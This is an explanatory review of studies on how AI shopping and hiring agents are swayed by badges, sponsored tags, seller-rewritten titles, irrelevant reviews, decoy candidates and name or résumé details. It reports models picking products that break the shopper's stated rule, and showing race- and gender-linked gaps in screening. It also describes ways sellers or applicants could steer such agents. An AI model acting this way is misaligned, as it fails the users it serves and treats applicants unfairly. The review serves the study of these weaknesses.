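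A text-only version of ACES supports this reading. It replaced the screenshot with a list in which every product had the same fields, including "sponsored" and "overall pick" marked true or false, so the tags had no colour or shape to attract attention. "Overall Pick" still multiplied the odds of a product being chosen by about 11 for GPT-4.1, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and "Sponsored" cut the odds to about a sixth for GPT-4.1. These effects were larger than with screenshots, possibly because an explicit field is harder to overlook than a small badge in a picture.

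The "Overall Pick" badge offset a price increase of 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the random price changes in the shop were rarely that large. For GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star in a product's rating multiplied the odds of it being chosen by 2.3, slightly more than "Overall Pick" did.

ACES also had GPT-4.1 act for a seller by rewriting the title of one product in each category. It used only the product's real features and could see how well competitors were selling. The products gained an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points of market share, depending on which model was buying. In three-quarters of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, the change was too small to tell from chance. The best-known exception is a desk pad whose new title moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" towards the front. Its share rose by 21.8 points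 when GPT-4.1 was buying, but by about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How little it takes to switch

In another ACES test, all eight products were identical except that one cost slightly less. Picking at random would miss the cheaper one 87.5% of the time. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 0.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1%, GPT-4.1 9% and the older GPT-4o 26%. Some models did worse when one product instead had a rating a tenth of a star higher. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher-rated product 29% of the time and GPT-4o 72%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it.

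Switching products for a 1% discount is right here, since there is no reason to pay more for the same item. But treating a small gap like a large one becomes a problem when the products differ in other ways. Cherep and colleagues tested for this with more pairs, whose gaps in price or rating ranged from small to large. Agents were more likely to choose a product if it was cheaper, but the size of the price gap mattered little, and even a doubling of the price added only a modest effect. For ratings, the main exception was Claude Sonnet 4, whose response grew with the size of the gap.

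They describe the pattern as nearly binary, because the choice depends on which product is ahead and hardly at all on the size of its lead. This is a poor rule for shoppers, since a buyer who would ignore a $2 saving on headphones may care a lot about a $40 one.

A more charitable explanation for the price results is that the agents read price as a sign of quality, as Llama may have done with the hotel rooms. These were real products from a catalogue, and headphones at half the price of a rival pair are probably worse. Buecheler and colleagues largely avoided that problem by using matched products, and in their tests the size of the price gap did matter. When one product had the line "chosen by over 10,000 customers" and a best-seller claim, GPT-4o picked it every time at equal prices, still preferred it at small premiums, and no longer preferred it at a premium of about 13%.

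### Do agents follow one cue at a time?

Cherep and colleagues suggest that the agents consider cues in a fixed order. An agent would compare ratings first and choose the higher-rated product. If the ratings were equal, it would choose the cheaper one, and it would consider the sales message only if the prices were also equal. The agent would never trade one attribute off against another, so it wouldn't have attribute weights in the usual sense.

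The main evidence is that price had a larger effect once ratings no longer differed. For Llama 4 Maverick, the effect rose from 30.2 points to 93.2. The effect of a message also grew when both ratings and prices were matched, from 18.7 points to 48.4 for o3. Similarly, when the user's profile named a single priority, the other attributes lost most of their effect.

But a weighted sum with fixed weights produces the same jump. Suppose a higher rating adds 4 to a product's score in the logit formula and a lower price adds 3.3. Suppose also that the two products in every pair differ in both rating and price, and that the higher-rated one is cheaper half of the time.

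- When one product has both advantages, its lead is 7.3 and the agent almost always picks it.
- When the advantages are split, the higher-rated product leads by only 0.7, and the agent picks it 67% of the time.
- Averaged over the two cases, a higher rating is worth about 67 points and a lower price about 33.
- When the ratings are equal, the cheaper product leads by 3.3, and the effect of price rises to 93 points.

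Llama 4 Maverick's actual figures were 64.7, 30.2 and 93.2. In this example, the weight on price did not increase, but a stronger attribute no longer outweighed it.

The pairs with equal ratings may well have had larger price gaps, too. The two products in an unmatched pair were next to each other on the price list, whereas the researchers searched up to ten places along the list to find two with equal ratings. Claude Sonnet 4's price effect moved in the opposite direction, falling from 32.5 to 20.4 points, which neither account predicts.

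A strict ranking of attributes also fails to explain the effect of sales messages. If price ranked above messages, a message should have no effect when prices differ. Yet in the set with matched ratings but different prices, messages still shifted GPT-4.1's choices by 41.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 43.8. Ranking messages first doesn't solve the problem, because then no price difference should outweigh a message.

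Buecheler and colleagues' results are even harder to fit into a ranking. With GPT-4o, the price at which a message stopped working depended on the message:

| Message on one of two matched headphones | Premium at which GPT-4o gives it up |
|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% |
| A neutral factual sentence | 2.0% |
| Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% |
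| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% |
| Number one best seller, chosen by over 100,000 customers | 21.4% |

The ranking could still explain the agent's choices if the agent ignored price gaps below some threshold, but each message would need a different threshold, which would make the ranking effectively a weighted sum. The researchers also put messages about popularity, experts and scarcity on the same product in every combination. If the agent followed only its top cue, the other messages should have had no effect. Instead, the effects looked additive, although with only six pairs of products the test could have missed a moderate departure from additivity.

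The table also shows that at equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with an extra neutral sentence, but gave up that preference for a 2% saving. Similarly, "recommended by audio experts" on a coffee machine was worth only 1.9% in price, while an endorsement from relevant experts was worth 21.6%. The conspicuousness of an extra line can therefore break a tie for GPT-4o, but the larger effects depend on the line's content. ABxLab's fully matched pairs had no neutral message as a control, so the mere presence of a message may explain some of their effect. It can't explain all of it, because agents avoided products with negative messages.

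The ACES results don't fit fixed weights either, although the evidence so far favours them. Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient of −1.623 implies that cutting one product's price by 10% multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 1.19. Among eight identical products, that should raise its chance of being chosen from 12.5% to 14.5%. In the test with identical products and a 10% discount, the model chose the discounted product every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did too, although the same calculation gives it a 15% chance.

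The models respond far more strongly to price when nothing else differs. Price may gain weight as the other attributes stop differing, which is the plausible part of the one-cue account. Or the model may become more consistent because it has less to compare, which would scale up all its weights by the same factor. An experimenter would need to test whether the exchange rate between two attributes, such as dollars per tenth of a star, changes as the others are made equal.

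For some models, the ranking is still a fair approximation. In a smaller test with three products at a time, the highest rating had an effect of 98 points on o3's choices, while a message had an effect of 4.9 points, which could be chance. Ratings alone would therefore predict o3's choices well. The agents' written reasoning only weakly supports the ranking. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o read this reasoning. The attributes mentioned in it matched the ones that affected choices, but the full order from rating to price to message was hard to find.

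### Newer models

All 17 models in ABxLab date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have replaced most of them. ACES shows how quickly such figures can go out of date. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, a slight bias against the top row became a clear bias toward it, and one fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share even though its listing hadn't changed.

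The directions of these effects seem more stable than their sizes. Besbes and colleagues have extended ACES to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report that a sponsored tag lowers a product's chance of selection, that the platform's own promotion raises it considerably, and that models prefer cheaper, higher-rated and more-reviewed products. The effect of position still varies by model.

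Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of 3,600 agents bought six items in a simulated grocery store, choosing between two products each time. In some runs, the store had already selected one of the two. In others, a label described one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

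Both nudges worked. When reasoning was turned up to high, the share of agents that kept the preselected product fell from 92% to 86%, while the share that followed the satisfaction label rose from 96% to 98%. This may be because a preselected box contains no information about the product, while a claim about customer satisfaction gives a model something to reason from. The drop for preselection came mainly from the larger models, and the rise for the label came mainly from the smaller ones.

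On ABxLab's scale, 96% is a gap of about 92 points between the two products, compared with 62.1 for GPT-4o, the model that messages moved most. The newer models are therefore at least as responsive to this kind of claim. The comparison is loose, because ABxLab averaged over ten messages, some of them weak, while the grocery store used one strong label.

Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, repeated the grocery experiment with three typed decision models, which pick an option without writing any text: Jev, Microsoft's Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1. Decision-1 chose the product with the satisfaction label 75% of the time, Jev 82% and d1 96%. All three chose the preselected product at least 97.5% of the time. Without a nudge, they chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time. Each product was the target in half of the runs, so this figure would be near 50%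 whatever the models preferred. It doesn't support Kaltenpoth and colleagues' interpretation that the models had almost no preference between the products. The models may have had strong preferences that the label overrode.

Price can still outweigh such a claim. In Buecheler and colleagues' price test, Jev chose an option that was 2% cheaper over one described as a best seller with over 10,000 customers.

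## Irrelevant reviews that draw a model to the wrong product

Most of the shopping agents in ABxLab and ACES had no detailed rule to follow, so an agent swayed by a badge or a best-seller line broke no instruction. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave models a rule with one right answer, then added reviews that were irrelevant to it. The reviews drew the models toward the wrong product, and negative reviews of that product did so almost as strongly as positive ones.

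Each of the 24 tasks listed two invented products, a budget and some requirements. The right answer was the cheapest product that met them all. One shopper wanted a charger with at least 65 watts of output, two USB ports and an Australian plug, for no more than A$60. The Aster Q1 met every requirement and cost A$49. The Aster Q2 cost A$44 but supplied only 60 watts, so the Q1 was correct. In half of the tasks, like this one, the wrong product was cheaper but failed one requirement, and in the other half it met the requirements but cost more.

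Before the task, the model received a message telling it to read an external document containing three short reviews of one product. The favourable reviews of the Q2 praised its box, its labels and the company's polite customer service. GPT-5.6 wrote the reviews without seeing any prices or specifications, and the researchers checked by hand that none changed a listed fact or reported a malfunction. Each task had five versions. Four had reviews praising or criticising either the right or the wrong product, and the fifth had no reviews.

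### Scoring from answer probabilities

The researchers used five open models: Google's Gemma 4 E4B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 3.3 70B. None of them reasoned before answering. Instead of counting choices, the researchers read off the probabilities of the two possible answers, "(A)" and "(B)", each two or three tokens long. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives L, the probability of the whole answer. The score for A is then

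P(A) = L_A / (L_A + L_B)

If L is 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, A scores 75%. The researchers averaged the scores over six prompt formats and both orders of the products.

This method detects small shifts that a count of choices could miss, but it doesn't show how often the final answer would change. A model that always gives its more probable answer would choose the same product whether the wrong one had a probability of 10% or 40%.

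### Mention matters more than praise

With no reviews, the wrong product had an average probability of 9.09%. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of review added to that probability.

| Model | Wrong product praised | Wrong product criticised | Right product praised | Right product criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19.28 | 19.66 | −2.99 | −0.41 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 29.91 | 25.83 | 1.21 | 4.26 |
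| Qwen3-32B | 17.19 | 16.10 | 4.30 | 5.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.29 | 20.33 | −2.29 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.52 | 3.59 | 0.53 | 1.70 |
| Average | 19.24 | 17.10 | 0.15 | 2.40 |

Praise raised the wrong product's probability to about 28%, and criticism raised it to about 26%. Moving the reviews from the right product to the wrong one raised the wrong product's probability by 16.89 points. Replacing criticism with praise raised the reviewed product's probability by only 2.19 points.

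The tone may have mattered so little because the reviews were about trivial things. The agents in ABxLab avoided products with negative messages, so models can count bad news against a product. The finding about tone doesn't suggest that a review saying a charger overheats would help sell it.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of wrong product, averaging the effects of praising the wrong product and criticising the right one. The reviews added 13.5 points when the wrong product failed a requirement and 8.1 when it only cost more. The larger effect for products the shopper had ruled out is worrying. But those products were also cheaper, and the shopper had asked for the lowest price, so price could explain part of the difference.

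Llama's shift of about 3.5 points was by far the smallest. In Buecheler and colleagues' price test, a neutral sentence mentioning a printed serial number was worth 2% of the price to GPT-4o, nothing to Llama, and at most 0.4% to the other models they report, including two Claude models. A mention alone doesn't sway every model. Three reviews in a separate document add much more text than one sentence in a listing, which may be why they could compete with an explicit rule.

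### Why reviews of the right product didn't help it

Reviews of the right product brought it no gain, even when they praised it. This is partly a ceiling effect. The right product started at 90.91%, so it could gain at most 9.09 points, while the wrong product could gain ten times as much.

The ceiling probably isn't the whole explanation. Praise multiplied the wrong product's odds by about four, from 0.10 to 0.40. If praise had also multiplied the right product's odds by four, the wrong product's probability would have fallen from 9.09% to about 2.5%, a drop of 6.6 points. Instead, it rose by 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.56 to 1.51, so a drop that large is unlikely. The calculation is rough because it assumes every task had the average baseline.

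Two effects could together explain the pattern. An irrelevant document might make a model less reliable, so that it chooses the wrong product more often whichever product the reviews are about. Mentioning a product might also make the model more likely to choose it. The two effects would add up when the reviews were about the wrong product and cancel out when they were about the right one. On the odds scale, the averages fit two effects of roughly equal size. The researchers would have needed an irrelevant document that mentioned neither product to separate them.

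Repetition is one possible reason a mention helps. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) shows that models give a higher probability to tokens already in the prompt, even random ones. Liu and Chu (2026) found the same for whole sentences in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*. But the product test scored the answers "(A)" and "(B)", not the product names, so repetition could only have affected the choice indirectly.

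### Cautious and less cautious decisions

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu also tested three closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7, but not on the product tasks. These models and the five open ones made 24 everyday choices between a more cautious action and a less cautious one. In one, an arts centre has a new folding sequence for 80 sets of greeting cards and can try it on ten sets first or use it on all of them.

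Before each choice, the researchers gave the model an invented report about other organisations. For the greeting cards, the report was an insurer's digest about workshops and other small businesses that had changed their procedures. In the negative version, some of the new procedures failed after a promising start, and in the positive version most kept working. Here the researchers sampled each prompt ten times with reasoning turned off and counted the choices. The table shows how often each model chose the less cautious action.

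| Model | No report | After a negative report | After a positive report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 40% | 40% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 45% | 40% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48% | 17% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43% | 7% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 1% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41% | 1% | 83% |

The closed models shifted more than the open ones after negative reports. Many of these shifts are larger than those in the product test, but they are weaker evidence of error because neither action is the right answer and the reports aren't clearly irrelevant. According to the insurer's negative digest, failures cost less where organisations had limited their first use of a new procedure, which is close to advice that the arts centre start with ten sets. But the digest also includes a warning that its records don't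 establish conditions elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop from 50% to under 1% across the 24 tasks therefore suggests that it gave too much weight to single reports about other organisations.

Real opinions from Reddit also swayed the open models. When the researchers replaced a passage in favour of buying a home with one in favour of renting, the probability of choosing to buy fell by about 56 percentage points on average. The passages described only their writers' own tastes, not the person in the question. The content of the text determined the direction of the shift in both this test and the one with reports, but it hardly mattered in the product test, perhaps because none of it could help to decide between the products.

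We do not know whether the closed models would make the product error. In a related study, *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to 11 test sets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, and to 48.0 with misleading text written to resemble the question. So irrelevant text can cause errors in a capable closed model, but many of the test questions are much harder than checking whether 60 watts is at least 65.

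### Does reasoning help?

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu tested the effect of reasoning only in Qwen3-32B, using decisions between a cautious and a less cautious option and a single prompt format. Positive reports raised the share of less cautious choices by 31 percentage points without reasoning and by 55 with it. Negative reports lowered the share by 24 points without reasoning and by 30 with it, but the difference between those two drops could be due to chance.

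The researchers also read 48 of the model's reasoning texts. All 48 cited the report in support of the recommended action, and 25 of them first mentioned a limit to the evidence, for example that it suggested a correlation, not a rule. One wrongly described the arts centre as part of the same system as the organisations in the report. The 48 texts weren't a random sample, and written reasoning doesn't necessarily show what caused the answer.

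Other experiments have found that longer reasoning can make distraction worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant mathematical statements in between. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier. Lee and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens on questions with distracting text.

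Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning made models less sensitive to a user's stated preference but more sensitive to examples of earlier choices (*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*).

Reasoning could still work in the product test, because a model that wrote out each requirement and checked both chargers against it might well ignore the reviews. The greeting-card decision allows no such check, so a model that reasons about it can easily end up just finding reasons to follow the report.

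### Might a model reasonably assume that the reviews matter?

One defence of the models is that people usually supply information because they think it matters. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, argues that expecting information to be relevant partly explains several apparent human biases. In a classic experiment, participants read about a man from a group of engineers and lawyers who enjoyed carpentry and mathematical puzzles. They judged him likely to be an engineer and largely ignored how many engineers were in the group.

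Schwarz and his colleagues repeated the experiment in *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, with only 44 students and a group that was 30% engineers. Participants put the chance that the man was an engineer at 76% when a psychologist had supposedly written the description, but at 40% when a computer had supposedly picked the sentences at random. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) reports a similar result for judgments of a product. Uninformative details weakened the effect of informative ones, but not when participants had reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied. Schwarz doesn't claim that conversational rules explain every bias.

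The argument applies fairly well to language models. People expect an assistant to use the documents they give it, and Gema and colleagues allow that considering everything in the prompt may be desirable. In the product test, the prompt told the model to read the document. A shopper who supplies three reviews of the Q2 and none of the Q1 might also seem interested in the Q2, which could explain why criticism helped the Q2 almost as much as praise did.

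Another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments gives this defence some support. They presented the reports from the cautious and less cautious decisions as the result of a tool call instead of a document from the user. Across the five open models, the average shift toward caution after negative reports fell from 29 points to 8, and the opposite shift after positive reports fell from 21 to 10. It may be reasonable for a model to treat a document the user supplied as more important to them than a tool's output. However, the tool version also moved the report to a different place in the conversation. Mistral lowered the first average because it became less cautious after negative reports in the tool version, but without Mistral the shift still fell from 30 points to 14. Telling the model that a computer had picked the product reviews at random would be closer to Schwarz's experiment.

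The defence is much weaker for the product test because the shopper stated the rule. The shopper asked for the lowest-priced product that met every requirement and said that the listed specifications were authoritative. The reviews might matter for some other purpose, but praise for a box doesn't raise a charger's power from 60 watts to 65. Even if the shopper liked the Q2, the question was which charger met the requirements. The model could have read the reviews, found nothing in them about power, ports, plug or price, and still answered Q1. With the greeting cards, it had no such rule to apply, so using the report was much easier to justify.

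## Screening job applicants

Some recruiters now ask language models to compare job applicants, and an applicant's chances can depend on who else is on the list. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play recruiters for six jobs, from welder to social psychologist. The models chose between two candidates, then between the same two plus a decoy, a third candidate who was clearly worse than one of them. The decoy should have made no difference, but in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and job, it made the model more likely to choose the candidate who was clearly better than the decoy.

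These were the candidates for a nursing job:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (the decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

The prompt described the two kinds of experience as equally important, so A and B tie with nine years in total each. C has one year less than A of each kind, so nobody should hire C while A is available. But C isn't clearly worse than B, because C has more experience of patient care.

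With fixed weights, adding C can't make A more likely to be chosen. If each year adds 1 to a candidate's score in the logit formula, A and B start at 50% each. Adding C lowers each to about 47% and gives C the remaining 6%. But both models chose A more often once C was on the list. GPT-4 almost always chose A when the candidates appeared in the order C, B, A, but almost never did when C was removed.

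The theories of changing weights only partly explain this. Under the salience formula with δ = 0.5, A and B both score 8 without C and 10 with C, so they still tie. Relative thinking does predict the result. C widens the range of clinical experience from 3–6 years to 2–6 years, so each year counts for less, which hurts B. But relative thinking can't explain the result for mechanical engineers, where the favoured candidate had a PhD and the rival had a bachelor's degree. A decoy with a master's degree didn't affect GPT-4's choices but one with a PhD did, although neither degree widened the range.

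A simpler explanation is that a decoy works best when it is easy to compare with the candidate it helps. This fits GPT-3.5's results, in which a decoy generally helped a candidate of the same gender more when the researchers indicated gender with "his" and "her". The decoy's gender made no significant difference to GPT-4 overall, so the evidence that irrelevant attributes strengthen the effect comes mainly from GPT-3.5.

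Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the decoy effect by submitting a second, weaker CV. An old copy of a CV in a company's database could trigger it by accident. The bias persisted on average even when the prompt explained decoys and warned against them. Both models are now obsolete, and a search found no tests of decoys in hiring on newer models.

### What raises and lowers a hiring score

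Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, estimated how much weight a model gives each attribute when it scores job candidates. The researchers, who work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, invented 10,800 software developers covering every combination of the attributes they wanted to test. They paired each developer with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated all 172,800 pairs from 0 to 10 on how likely the client was to hire the developer.

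The reference developer was a European man with a master's degree, a strong reputation on the platform, and the skills, experience and daily rate the client wanted. The table shows how much the score changed when one attribute differed.

| Difference from the reference developer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project needs | −2.25 |
| No completed projects on the platform | −1.2 |
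| Only one completed project | −0.56 |
| Quite different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Similar but not identical skills | −0.3 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Prefers remote work when the client wants someone on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 |

The effects of the two kinds of name could easily be due to chance. Most of the larger weights make sense because the project descriptions asked for certain skills and at least five years of experience. But the penalty for newcomers is large. A newcomer with the right skills lost about as many points as someone with one completed project and quite different skills.

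The penalty for a low daily rate is harder to justify. Gemini marked developers down for charging less than the client's €400, and in some of its explanations it took a low rate as a sign of inexperience, although every profile included the developer's experience. Llama may have treated hotel prices in a similar way. But Gemini was asked how likely the client was to hire the developer, so it may have been predicting what clients do instead of judging who was best.

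A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in the scores. This is evidence against the idea that models consider one cue at a time, at least when they score applicants separately. The weights changed when Gemini ranked three developers together. Skills became by far the most important attribute, and names and education gained weight. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that minor attributes help separate otherwise similar candidates. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they drew the groups of three at random, and the developers in most groups would have differed in several major attributes. The ranking test is hard to assess because the paper prints the scoring prompt for both tasks.

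Despite its title, the paper has no data on human preferences. It proposes asking recruiters to rate the same profiles, then using the ratings to recommend real candidates to them, which would give the recruiters a reason to answer honestly. Without those ratings, nobody can tell whether Gemini gives reputation or price more weight than recruiters do.

### Do models shortlist applicants who meet every requirement?

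*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) used each job's requirements as the benchmark. For each of 14 jobs in India, GPT-5.6 wrote a résumé that met every requirement but included none of the employer's preferred qualifications. The researchers then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. For a software engineer, SQL was required and experience with Docker, a tool for packaging software, was preferred. Four open-weight models each judged all 210 résumés 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

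The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the largest edits moved the model's judgment in the right direction.

| Model | Shortlisted less often without three requirements | Shortlisted more often with three extras | Lower score without three requirements | Higher score with three extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 0 | 14 | 9 |
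| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The paper doesn't give an overall shortlist rate for applicants who met every requirement, but the table shows that some were rejected. An applicant whom a model always shortlists can't gain from extra qualifications. MiniMax-M3 must therefore have rejected the fully qualified applicant at least once in two of the jobs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in four.

The opposite error looks more common. For 12 of the 14 jobs, Nemotron-3-Ultra was no less likely to shortlist an applicant who lacked three requirements. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version of the software engineer every time, even though the average score it gave fell from 72 to 59.5 when three requirements were missing. Yes-or-no answers can therefore miss a difference that shows up in a model's scores.

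When missing requirements or extra qualifications did affect scores, the requirements usually counted for more, as they should. For the software engineer role, GPT-OSS-120B took off about 20 points for missing SQL and 11 for missing experience with web interfaces. Each extra qualification added about 2 points.

Part of the problem is that the models overlooked missing qualifications. When asked to check for specific qualifications, all four models reliably found the added extras but noticed missing requirements only 26% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. A qualification that is present may be easier to notice than one that is missing. Some of the edits may also have been ambiguous, since human experts agreed with an edit's intended effect in only about 80% of their judgments.

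All four models also chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. Scoring each résumé separately avoids the effect of order. But Roy and colleagues found that the score at which a model would shortlist someone varied by model, from about 53 to 73, so an employer can't use the same cutoff for every model.

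*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents the method that Roy and colleagues adapted. In its tests, larger and newer models were generally better at choosing the more qualified applicant, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs. But when two applicants were equally qualified, models often failed to call it a tie, so irrelevant details could determine the choice.

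### Names associated with race

An applicant's name is the irrelevant detail that researchers have tested most. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created pairs of applicants with identical education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Fourteen models decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs, with four pairs for almost every one of the 6,007 real job postings.

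A positive gap in the table means that the model invited applicants with White-associated names more often.

| Model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 |
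| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 |

The gaps for GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B could be due to chance, as could those for the two models not shown, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-OSS-120B. The gaps for Gemini and Grok are also doubtful after allowing for the number of models tested. That leaves seven models with clear evidence of favouring Black-associated names. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the earlier bias, but the study includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the evidence for a change over time is weak.

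Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs. Its average gap of 3.01 points implies that it favoured the Black-associated name in about 2,180 of these pairs and the White-associated name in about 1,460. Particular names, or combinations of a name and a job, may therefore affect an individual applicant more than the average suggests.

None of this shows how models respond to unusual names. The researchers chose the names for their association with race, and a model may also connect them with class, education or the history of discrimination. Some of the names may also be rarer than others, but the audit can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of those associations. That would require names that differ in frequency but suggest the same things about the applicant, and such names are hard to find even among the ordinary first names used in tests outside hiring.

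The results for gender also depend on what the model has to decide. Gao and colleagues found that most newer models invited women slightly more often than men. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a suitable salary for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Every model's average estimate was about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

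Names and pronouns explain only part of that gap, because the male and female versions also used different descriptions. One version of an applicant was an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the other was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The men's wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. The wording has some relevance to salary, since a technical lead and a people manager may do different work for different pay.

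### Hobbies, languages and presentation

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, came closest to testing unusual hobbies. They took 100 résumés without names, each for a different job in Singapore, and added a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They used 40 versions of this section, each designed to suggest the applicant's ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and sex. None of the jobs required a particular language.

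Eighteen models compared each résumé with an identical one that lacked the section. With a win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5, résumés with the section averaged between 0.56 and 0.65, depending on the ethnicity they suggested and the type of job. These averages are all above the 0.5 expected if the models ignored the section. Résumés with Chinese-associated details scored highest, and those with Malay- and Indian-associated details generally scored lowest.

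Adding one line about languages to a résumé could sway a model's choice. GPT-5 mini gave résumés listing English and Mandarin an average score of 0.89 against otherwise identical résumés listing no languages. Even the lowest-scoring language line got about 0.76. Much of the preference was therefore for having any language line. Similarly, GPT-4o preferred headphones described with an extra neutral sentence. Mistral Small 3.2 showed almost no preference between résumés, at about 0.51. GPT-5 mini's preference isn't necessarily an error, because a second language can be useful even when the advertisement doesn't ask for one.

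The extra length probably doesn't explain the advantage, because longer versions of the section did no better than shorter ones. The content also mattered when models scored the résumés separately. On average, each ethnic and gender group reached the top score in only about 30% of jobs. If the models had ignored the added details, all 41 résumés for a job would have tied for the top score.

Tan and colleagues didn't test whether rare hobbies helped or hurt. Their lists include common interests, such as baking and football, and less common ones, such as restoring vintage guitars and keeping ornamental fish. They released their data, so someone could check whether the more unusual of the five versions written for each group did better. But the versions also differ in their activities and volunteering, and a robotics club could easily have more effect than an unusual hobby.

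Presentation can affect the result even when the facts stay the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) presented 102 invented applicants in five styles, including polished prose and text with the kind of errors file conversion can introduce. Six small open models scored each résumé. Changing the style of both résumés in a pair changed the result of the comparison 29% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Not all of these changes were reversals, since they include ties that became wins and wins that became ties. Because both résumés always changed style together, the experiment can't show whether a polished résumé has an advantage over a plain one.

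### A test of unusual details

No experiment found so far varies how unusual a hobby, credential or career path is while keeping the job-relevant qualifications the same. A test using hobbies would have a clear benchmark, because Castleman and colleagues count unrelated hobbies among the things that shouldn't affect selection for most jobs. The prompt could also tell the model to judge applicants only on the listed requirements.

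An experimenter could start with ten equally qualified accountants and add one hobby to each résumé. In one set, nine would play the piano and one would play the theremin, an electronic instrument played without touching it. Another set would reverse the numbers. If the model treated the lone theremin player differently from the other nine but not the lone pianist, how rare the hobby is in general would seem to matter. If it treated both differently, standing out from the group would be the better explanation. Sets in which everyone had the same hobby would provide a baseline, and rotating the hobbies and the order of the résumés would prevent either from favouring one applicant.

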